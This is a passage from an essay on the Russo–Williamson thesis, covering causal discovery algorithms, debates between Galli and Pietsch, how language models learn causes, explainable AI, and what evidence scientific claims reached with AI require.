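Perhaps inflammation helps the bacterium to grow (X→Y), or perhaps the bacterium causes the inflammation (Y→X). Half of the people carry the bacterium, and inflammation is present in 80 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of non-carriers, so the table stays the same if the two variables are swapped. Both explanations fit all four numbers exactly, and testing a million people would not distinguish them if the proportions stayed the same.

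The difference appears when someone intervenes. Pearl writes do(Y=1) for forcing Y to take the value 1, which here means giving everyone the bacterium:

- If X→Y, then P(X=1 | do(Y=1)) = 0.5.
- If Y→X, then P(X=1 | do(Y=1)) = 0.8.

If X→Y, the bacterium has no effect on inflammation, so the rate of inflammation stays the same. If Y→X, the rate rises to 80 per cent. A doctor would care more about the opposite intervention, a drug that removed the bacterium from everyone. The drug would cut the rate to 20 per cent if Y→X, but would not change it if X→Y.

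Causal discovery algorithms, which search data for possible causal structures, can sometimes break such a tie by using a further variable. Suppose the researchers also know who has recently taken antibiotics, and find that these people carry the bacterium more often. If the bacterium causes inflammation, people who took antibiotics should have more inflammation too. If inflammation instead helps the bacterium to grow, antibiotics and inflammation need not be linked in the whole sample, but they usually will be among carriers. A carrier who took no antibiotics is more likely to have inflammation, because something else probably allowed the bacterium to grow. If an algorithm finds this second pattern, the researchers can conclude that X→Y.

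Inferring causes from variation in data requires assumptions, and Galli describes two that are standard in this field. The causal Markov condition lets researchers infer a causal connection from a statistical dependence, and the faithfulness condition lets them infer from independence that there is no such connection. Faithfulness would fail if, say, a drug helped patients in one way and harmed them in another, and the effects cancelled out. Many algorithms also assume that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. Even then, the result is often several possible causal structures. If the link between antibiotics and inflammation existed in the whole sample but vanished among people with the same bacterial status, the bacterium could be a step between the other two, in either direction, or a cause of both.

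Other methods make assumptions about the form of the relationship. Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2026), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, describe additive noise models, which treat the effect as some function of the cause plus random noise that has nothing to do with the cause:

Y = f(X) + U, with U independent of X

If researchers fit such a model in the wrong direction, the leftover noise will typically depend on the supposed cause, which reveals the mistake. This can't help with the gut table, because the table is symmetrical. Researchers would instead need another variable or an experiment, such as giving a random half of the patients a drug against the bacterium.

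Causal discovery does not require a description of how inflammation helps a bacterium or how a bacterium inflames the gut. It is therefore a serious alternative to Russo's approach if researchers have good grounds for its assumptions.

### Galli's objections and Pietsch's reply

Serena Galli argues that variational induction would face problems even with an error-free data set containing every possible combination of the variables. She raises the problem of direction, and adds that recording when things happened does not help if researchers measured everything at the same time. By-products pose a related problem. If one thing always produces both a disease and a harmless symptom, the two always vary together. Nobody can hold one fixed while changing the other, so the method of difference cannot show that the symptom is harmless.

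Backup causes are a further difficulty. In a well-known example, a traveller in the desert has two enemies. One poisons his water and the other drills a hole in the bottle, so he dies of thirst before he can drink the poison. A table of many travellers that recorded only poison, holes and deaths would show that everyone with at least one enemy died. It would look the same if poison and thirst had both contributed to the deaths of the travellers with two enemies. Researchers could also record whether each traveller drank, but Galli argues that adding variables rules out some causal structures while leaving others that fit the data equally well.

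Her most practical objection is that good predictions are no evidence that an algorithm has found causes. She cites a 2022 study by Sammut and colleagues, who analysed tumour tissue from breast cancer patients and trained a model to predict how they would respond to chemotherapy. The model also worked on a separate group of patients and could spare people a useless treatment. But suppose it showed that three signalling pathways were overactive in resistant tumours. As with blood glucose and colon cancer, the correlation would not show which pathways, if any, caused the resistance. Researchers would have to do experiments to choose a target for a new drug.

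In *Big Data and Causation*, Pietsch (2026) accepts that several causal structures can fit the same data. He argues that this is not a problem, because those structures all imply the same claims about what makes a difference to what, and so about what people can predict and manipulate. His argument needs three premises, which he admits are controversial. The first is that every causal claim is relative to a particular background. The second is that causal structures matter only as guides to prediction and manipulation. The third is that the world is strictly deterministic in the relevant respects, so that a single exception refutes a claim of causal relevance in a given background.

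Pietsch illustrates the first premise with a woman named Anna, who wears her raincoat when it rains. A visitor from another planet who only saw her outdoors might think that her raincoat made the street wet. Pietsch accepts that the coat and the wet street are difference makers for each other as long as Anna stays outdoors, though he concedes that this "may sound odd". Once the visitor has also seen her take the coat off indoors while the street stays wet, the visitor can tell that the coat isn't what makes the street wet.

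Pietsch infers the direction of causation from time order where it is known, and otherwise from the effects of an outside intervention. If someone strikes the third billiard ball in a row with a cue, the first two don't move, which shows that motion passes only one way along the row. In a row of interlocking cogwheels, by contrast, turning the third would turn all of them.

These answers work, but only with substantial concessions. To learn from the struck ball, an observer has to know that the cue touched only that ball, which is already causal knowledge. If nothing outside the system ever disturbs it, someone has to disturb it deliberately, which is an experiment. Pietsch still holds that observation alone can be enough, and he could point out that such disturbances sometimes occur naturally. In the case of the gut bacterium, however, the people who most need to know the direction of causation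 are doctors considering a drug that no one has tried. They want to know what would happen outside the background they have observed, and the two structures agree only within it.

Requiring determinism is also a serious drawback in medicine. In the gut table, 200 of the 1,000 people are exceptions, so under the strict rule neither variable counts as causally relevant until researchers find a narrower background with no exceptions. Pietsch thinks variational induction can be extended to probabilities, but his reply to Galli relies on the deterministic version.

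The two are closer on prediction than they seem. Pietsch grants that machine learning programs only approximate variational induction, so a model may pick out a good stand-in for a cause and be useful only for prediction. He insists that reliable prediction still requires a causal connection, even if it is only a shared cause. Among enough random sequences of ones and zeros, for instance, one will match the binary digits of pi for a long stretch, but the match doesn't help predict the next digit. This is a good argument against the view that correlations can predict reliably without any causal connection, but it leaves open Galli's question of which pathway to target.

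### Learning causes from text

Pietsch has since applied his account to large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. During training, the model predicts hidden words, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Suppose the training text translates "dog" into German as "Hund" and into French as "chien", and "cat" into German as "Katze". A model that ignored either the animal or the language would get at least one translation wrong. Reducing the error therefore tends to make the model's predictions depend on the words that make a difference to the translation. Pietsch also notes that developers look for varied text and usually delete repeated sentences, which would be strange if the models learned by counting repetitions.

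He acknowledges that when two words always appear together, the program can't determine which of them matters. He adds that the connections it learns may be causal but may also come from grammar or definitions, and that they reflect causes in the world only if the developers chose suitable text.

His own mathematics points to a further limit. Suppose a word follows a certain context in a proportion y of cases, and the program gives it the probability x. The average error, on the standard measure, is:

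−y ln x − (1 − y) ln(1 − x)

This is lowest when x = y, so training pushes the program's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. A program trained on the gut table would learn that 80 per cent of carriers have inflammation, which is correct whether inflammation is the cause or the effect. Language models learn from far richer material, including reports of experiments and descriptions of mechanisms. They can pick up true causal claims from it, but some of the evidence for those claims came from the kinds of research Russo asks for.

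### Is the dispute about the word "establish"?

Kungurtsev and colleagues think much of the confusion comes from the word "cause". They survey its use from physics to anthropology and conclude that, in each field, giving a cause means describing a mechanism in terms the field's experts accept. A graph that passes statistical tests doesn't do this, so in their view "causal machine learning" gives the word a new meaning. They also report that they could not find any study of real data in which a causal graph passed all of its independence tests. Even so, they think the methods provide useful evidence, to be combined with other kinds, especially in biology and the social sciences.

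That advice is close to Russo's, but the argument from meaning is weaker than hers. Doctors were not misusing language when they said aspirin relieved pain, although they couldn't describe how. The Russo–Williamson thesis avoids this problem because it is about evidence, not meaning.

Part of the dispute between Russo and Pietsch is about the meaning of "establish". In *Is causal inference just statistical inference?*, Williamson (2025) contrasts the weak view that statistics helps to establish causes with the strong view that nothing else is needed. He suggests that the strong view contributed to the replication crisis, because scientists who treat an association as an established cause have to retract the causal claim when the association fails to reappear. His evidence is that the view and the crisis arose at about the same time and that the view could plausibly have led to the crisis,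 which does not meet his own standard for establishing a cause. Pietsch mostly makes the more modest claim that algorithms approximate causal structure and can guide action. He and Russo could agree that a program has found a likely cause worth testing, but that nobody has yet established it in Williamson's demanding sense.

Their methods also overlap, because Pietsch recommends what Shan and Williamson would call a mechanistic study. He proposes telling the poisoned traveller from the thirsty one by finding an intermediate step, such as drinking the water, and changing it separately.

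Russo and Pietsch still disagree about whether observed variation could ever be enough to reveal causes without prior causal knowledge. Pietsch says that it could, if the cases are homogeneous. In the room with the light switches, people know to ignore the switch on the oven, which he attributes to "robust intuitions" about what might be relevant. Those intuitions come from knowing roughly how houses are wired. A researcher with thousands of molecular measurements has much less background knowledge of this kind, and evidence about mechanisms is one of the main ways to find out what has to be held fixed. Pietsch could answer that people first learned about wiring by observing variation. That may be true, and his view could then be right about where causal knowledge ultimately comes from, but Russo's is the better guide for a researcher deciding what to do next with a data set.

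## What the argument means for science done with AI

Russo has written about AI for several years, but mostly about how people and machines produce knowledge together rather than the evidence that a causal claim needs. Russo (2022), in *Techno-Scientific Practices*, examines the role of instruments in science, which she thinks philosophers of science have largely ignored. She summarised the argument in a 2023 talk, the Center for Cyber-Social Dynamics' *Exploring the Future of Human-AI Partnerships in Knowledge Production with Federica Russo*. One of her examples is exposome research, where nobody could measure the molecular traces of pollution in blood, or analyse so many of them, without machines. She thinks these machines both help researchers see better and help create part of what they study. Her other example is the history of ideas, where scholars combine software that analyses large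 collections of text with their own close reading.

Russo calls this joint production *poiesis*, from the Greek for making. She thinks one has to work out case by case what instruments and people each contribute, and that it is a mistake to assume either does everything. Because people design the algorithms, they can decide how much autonomy to give them, and they remain responsible for the result.

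At the Center for Cyber-Social Dynamics, the philosopher Ramon Alvarado raised a difficulty from the work of Paul Humphreys. Scientists build computational tools to do things that people can't, in ways that people can't follow. The better the tools become, the less people understand how the tools reach their results. Russo said she had no definite position on this, but that people could refuse to let it happen: "the gap is too big, we don't want that gap". She also questioned whether a method that nobody understands is a better way to get knowledge. She suggested that the field of AI could learn from medicine, where governments gradually introduced rules for approving drugs and monitoring their side effects, partly in response to scandals. Russo explained how people could keep control, but didn't settle whether they would sometimes learn more by giving it up.

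*Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI* (Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans, 2024) is more specific about what people should control. Russo and her colleagues want people to base their trust on the process that leads to an AI system's output instead of on the output itself. They think experts and non-experts should be able to inspect every stage of that process, from design to use, including the values behind the choices made at each stage.

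Software that scores American patients for their risk of misusing opioids shows why this could matter. Pozzi and Durán (2024), in *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, report that doctors cannot see how the software arrives at a score, and that some of the data it uses are poor indicators of misuse. Doctors are still under pressure to act on the scores, and some patients have lost their medication or their doctor. Pozzi and Durán also want to join ethics to the theory of knowledge, but they think Russo and her co-authors still treat explainability and fairness separately. In Pozzi and Durán's view, the ethical features of a case help determine which explanation a doctor ought to accept.

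Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, disagree with both pairs of claims as applied to automated research. They discuss the Robot Scientist, a system from 2004 that can propose hypotheses, design and carry out experiments, and interpret the results. They argue that forming and testing hypotheses with such a system involves only epistemic values, such as accuracy. That may be true while the system is running, but Russo and her co-authors could reply that somebody had already decided what it should study and how much evidence would be enough, and that the second decision depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be.

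Russo continues to work on both causality and AI, but largely in separate publications. Her 2022 book returns to causality in a chapter on information transmission, which was also the subject of her work with Illari. Neither the book nor the paper with Schliesser and Wagemans simply applies the 2007 thesis to machine learning, and her later papers on AI, all co-authored, address other topics. *Synthetic Socio-Technical Systems* (Bisconti, McIntyre and Russo, 2024) extends the idea of poiesis to generative AI. *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI* (McIntyre, Conover and Russo, 2025) argues that public trust in the technology depends on politicians, the media and universities as well as on AI companies. *Tools or crutches?* (Balzan, Angeli and colleagues, including Russo, 2026) proposes an "autonomy budget" to help teachers decide how much of their thinking students should hand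 over to a machine. Utrecht University also lists a 2025 chapter by Russo on causation and correlation in medicine.

### What follows from the thesis

The implications for AI described here are inferred from the wording of the Russo–Williamson thesis, and Russo might not accept all of them. The thesis concerns what evidence exists and does not require a human to have gathered it. If the Robot Scientist's experiments established both a correlation and a mechanism, they would support a causal claim just as well as the same experiments done by hand. Other scientists would still need access to the evidence, because they could hardly treat a claim as established, in Williamson's demanding sense, if they could not examine the experiments behind it.

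The thesis is more permissive on this point than Russo's own view of AI. A laboratory with no people could satisfy the thesis, but it would hardly be a partnership between people and AI.

The thesis does not apply to pure prediction or to mathematics. A mathematical proof shows that a conclusion follows from axioms, and a computer can check every step, so there is no confounder to rule out and no mechanism to find.

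The argument applies when someone presents a pattern found by a model as a cause, or acts in a way that only makes sense if it is one. A high opioid score might be a fair forecast of misuse. But a doctor who stops a patient's medication because of the score is assuming that stopping it will prevent harm, and the score is not evidence for that.

### Explaining a model and explaining the world

A large machine learning model has so many adjustable weights that even its developers may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Researchers in "explainable AI" build tools to describe what the answer depended on. People can easily mistake such a description for an explanation of the phenomenon being modelled.

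*Integrating Evidence into the Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Decision Support* (Love, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers had trained neural networks that seemed highly accurate at detecting the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues then showed that the networks relied on features of the images that had nothing to do with the disease, and that the networks failed in new hospitals. Suppose that one of these features was a label printed by a hospital that treated many COVID-19 patients. An explanation that mentioned the label would be correct about the model and would give doctors a good reason to distrust it, but they would learn nothing from it about what the virus does to the lungs.

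One popular tool, LIME, fits a simple model to the answers that the complicated model gives for cases like the one in question. Let f be the complicated model, g the simple one and d a measure of the distance between their answers. Love and colleagues express the similarity of two such models as:

E[d(f(x), g(x))] ≤ ε

The formula requires the average distance between the two models' answers, over the inputs x, to be no greater than some small number ε. It compares the models with each other, not with lungs or viruses. Even if ε were zero, g would only reproduce f's answers, including its mistakes. Love and colleagues, following the philosopher Juan Durán, conclude that these tools explain *how* a model produced an output. Explaining *why* something happens requires evidence that one thing really depends on another.

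Durán has also written a chapter on explaining machine learning for *The Routledge Handbook of Causality and Causal Methods*, edited by Illari and Russo (2025), which includes a group of chapters on how technology helps or hinders causal reasoning. Durán discusses "manipulationist" approaches, on which a cause is, roughly, something one could change in order to change its effect. Models are well suited to this kind of investigation because a researcher can alter one input thousands of times, keep the others fixed and record what happens to the output, which gives excellent evidence of correlation. She can also study the network's weights to find the mechanism. With both kinds of evidence, she could establish, by the standard of the thesis, that the label caused the network to report COVID-19. The claim that the virus caused a shadow on someone's lung is separate and needs evidence from patients.

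A conclusion that a machine reaches in one setting may not hold in another, as when the X-ray networks failed in new hospitals. Van Eck and González Barman (2025) call this the problem of transferability in *Technology-driven causal inference*, another chapter of the handbook. They propose explaining what would have happened if something had been different, with explanations chosen to suit the role of the person asking. That should help doctors and developers get answers to their different questions. Evidence of a mechanism would also help, because a hospital could then check whether the same mechanism was at work in its own patients.

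### Evidential Pluralism on the building site

Love and colleagues, who do not include Russo or Williamson, use Evidential Pluralism in a framework for AI tools that advise construction managers. The framework is a theoretical proposal based on a literature review, not a working system.

Designers would first specify who needs an explanation and what for, then look for evidence about which variables belong in the model. Accident records might show that injuries are more common when people work a lot of overtime. Evidence from association studies would need support from studies of mechanisms, such as interviews that trace how an accident happened. Love and colleagues treat the results of LIME and a similar tool, SHAP, as evidence of association only. Finally, managers would try out the explanations, and the designers would revise any that the managers misunderstood.

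This is a sensible use of the thesis, but one of the paper's examples shows how easily a claim about the model can be mistaken for a claim about the world. A site supervisor uses a tool that puts the chance of a serious incident at 72 per cent. The figure would fall to 28 per cent if the share of inexperienced workers dropped from 40 per cent to below 20 per cent and inspectors checked the scaffolding twice a week instead of once. Love and colleagues take this to mean that the changes could greatly reduce the chance of an incident. Strictly, it means only that the model would give a lower figure for a site with those characteristics.

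Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose that careful firms run 50 sites and careless firms run another 50. Incidents occur at 10 per cent of the careful firms' sites and 50 per cent of the careless firms' sites, however often anyone inspects the scaffolding. Careful firms mostly inspect twice a week, and careless firms mostly once:

| Inspections | Careful firms' sites | Careless firms' sites | Incidents | Rate |
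|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 40 | 10 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 18% |
| Once a week | 10 | 40 | 1 + 20 = 21 | 42% |

A model with data only on inspections would correctly predict fewer incidents at sites inspected twice a week. From an accurate explanation of the model, the supervisor would learn that a second inspection lowers the prediction from 42 to 18 per cent. But in this example, adding that inspection would not affect safety. Data on the firms would reveal the mistake, and a study of the mechanism might too, if it found that nobody was repairing the faults the inspectors reported.

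The framework makes this confusion harder to avoid because Love and colleagues use "mechanism studies" for both research on how an event occurs and research on how an AI model works. Only the first kind can show that inspections prevent accidents. Love and colleagues also rank evidence on a ten-level scale, with reviews of randomised trials at the top, tests of machine learning models on levels seven and eight, and expert opinion at the bottom. Williamson objects to evidence-based medicine's ranking of studies by design. Love and colleagues soften their ranking for construction, where trials are rarely feasible, by giving more weight to long field studies that reveal mechanisms.

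Later work offers some ways to improve the framework. Van Eck and González Barman also start from what different users need to know, and they are concerned with transferability, which matters in an industry where no two sites are alike. Jones and colleagues suggested in 2026 that reviewers could write checklists for kinds of mechanistic study that have none, and designers could do the same for AI explanations. The first item might be whether an explanation is about the model or the building site. To find out whether any of this leads to better decisions, someone would have to compare managers who use such a tool with managers who don't.

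### Finding an enzyme and explaining what it does

Suppose that AI agents search DNA databases and find an unknown enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a defence that bacteria use against viruses and that biologists have adapted for editing genes. The thesis gives no reason to doubt that the agents found something. A claim about what the enzymes do in a cell would be causal, but the claim that certain genes exist and look like other genes is not, just as Venter's detection of unknown species in sea water was not. To test whether the system protects bacteria from viruses, biologists could remove it from some bacteria, expose these and unaltered bacteria to a virus, and compare how many survived. They would also want to know what the enzymes do to the virus. The resemblance to CRISPR is some evidence about the mechanism, since related enzymes often work in related ways, but it is mainly useful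 for choosing which experiments to try first.

The thesis does not address who would deserve credit for such a find, but Russo's work on AI bears on the question. If people and instruments produce knowledge together, finding out how much each contributed means examining a record of the search, which is the kind of inspection she and her co-authors recommend. The record would also help in weighing the evidence if a second team reported the same system, because an independent search would add much more support than one that drew on the first team's work.

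### If tests become cheap

If agents can find such systems faster than biologists can test them, untested hypotheses will pile up. That may be temporary, because AI has made patterns easy to find and could soon make mechanisms easy to test as well. A laboratory full of machines like the Robot Scientist might work through a long list of unknown enzymes in days.

This would make the thesis less important in practice, but it would not refute it, because the machines would be supplying the evidence the thesis requires. The warning against stopping at a correlation matters most when testing the mechanism is slow and expensive. If one system could find a correlation and test the mechanism in the same afternoon, few scientists would be tempted to stop at the correlation.

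How soon that happens will depend on the subject. Biologists can test in a dish whether an enzyme cuts DNA, but an air pollutant may take decades to cause cancer, and researchers cannot deliberately expose people to it. A simulation would be quicker, but it shows only what would happen if its assumptions about the body were correct. Checking those assumptions takes evidence from real bodies. AI can help researchers make better use of existing blood samples and medical records, so it may shorten some of this work, but not all of it.

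A language model can already write a persuasive account of how almost anything might cause almost anything else, even if nobody has tested the mechanism. This is awkward for Gillies's weaker version of the thesis, which requires only an established correlation and a plausible mechanism. If scientists can get a plausible-sounding mechanism for any correlation on request, the second requirement will rule out very little. Gillies could answer that a mechanism is plausible only if it fits what scientists already know, however persuasive the account. That is a reasonable standard, but somebody still has to check each account against the evidence, which will often take longer than writing it.
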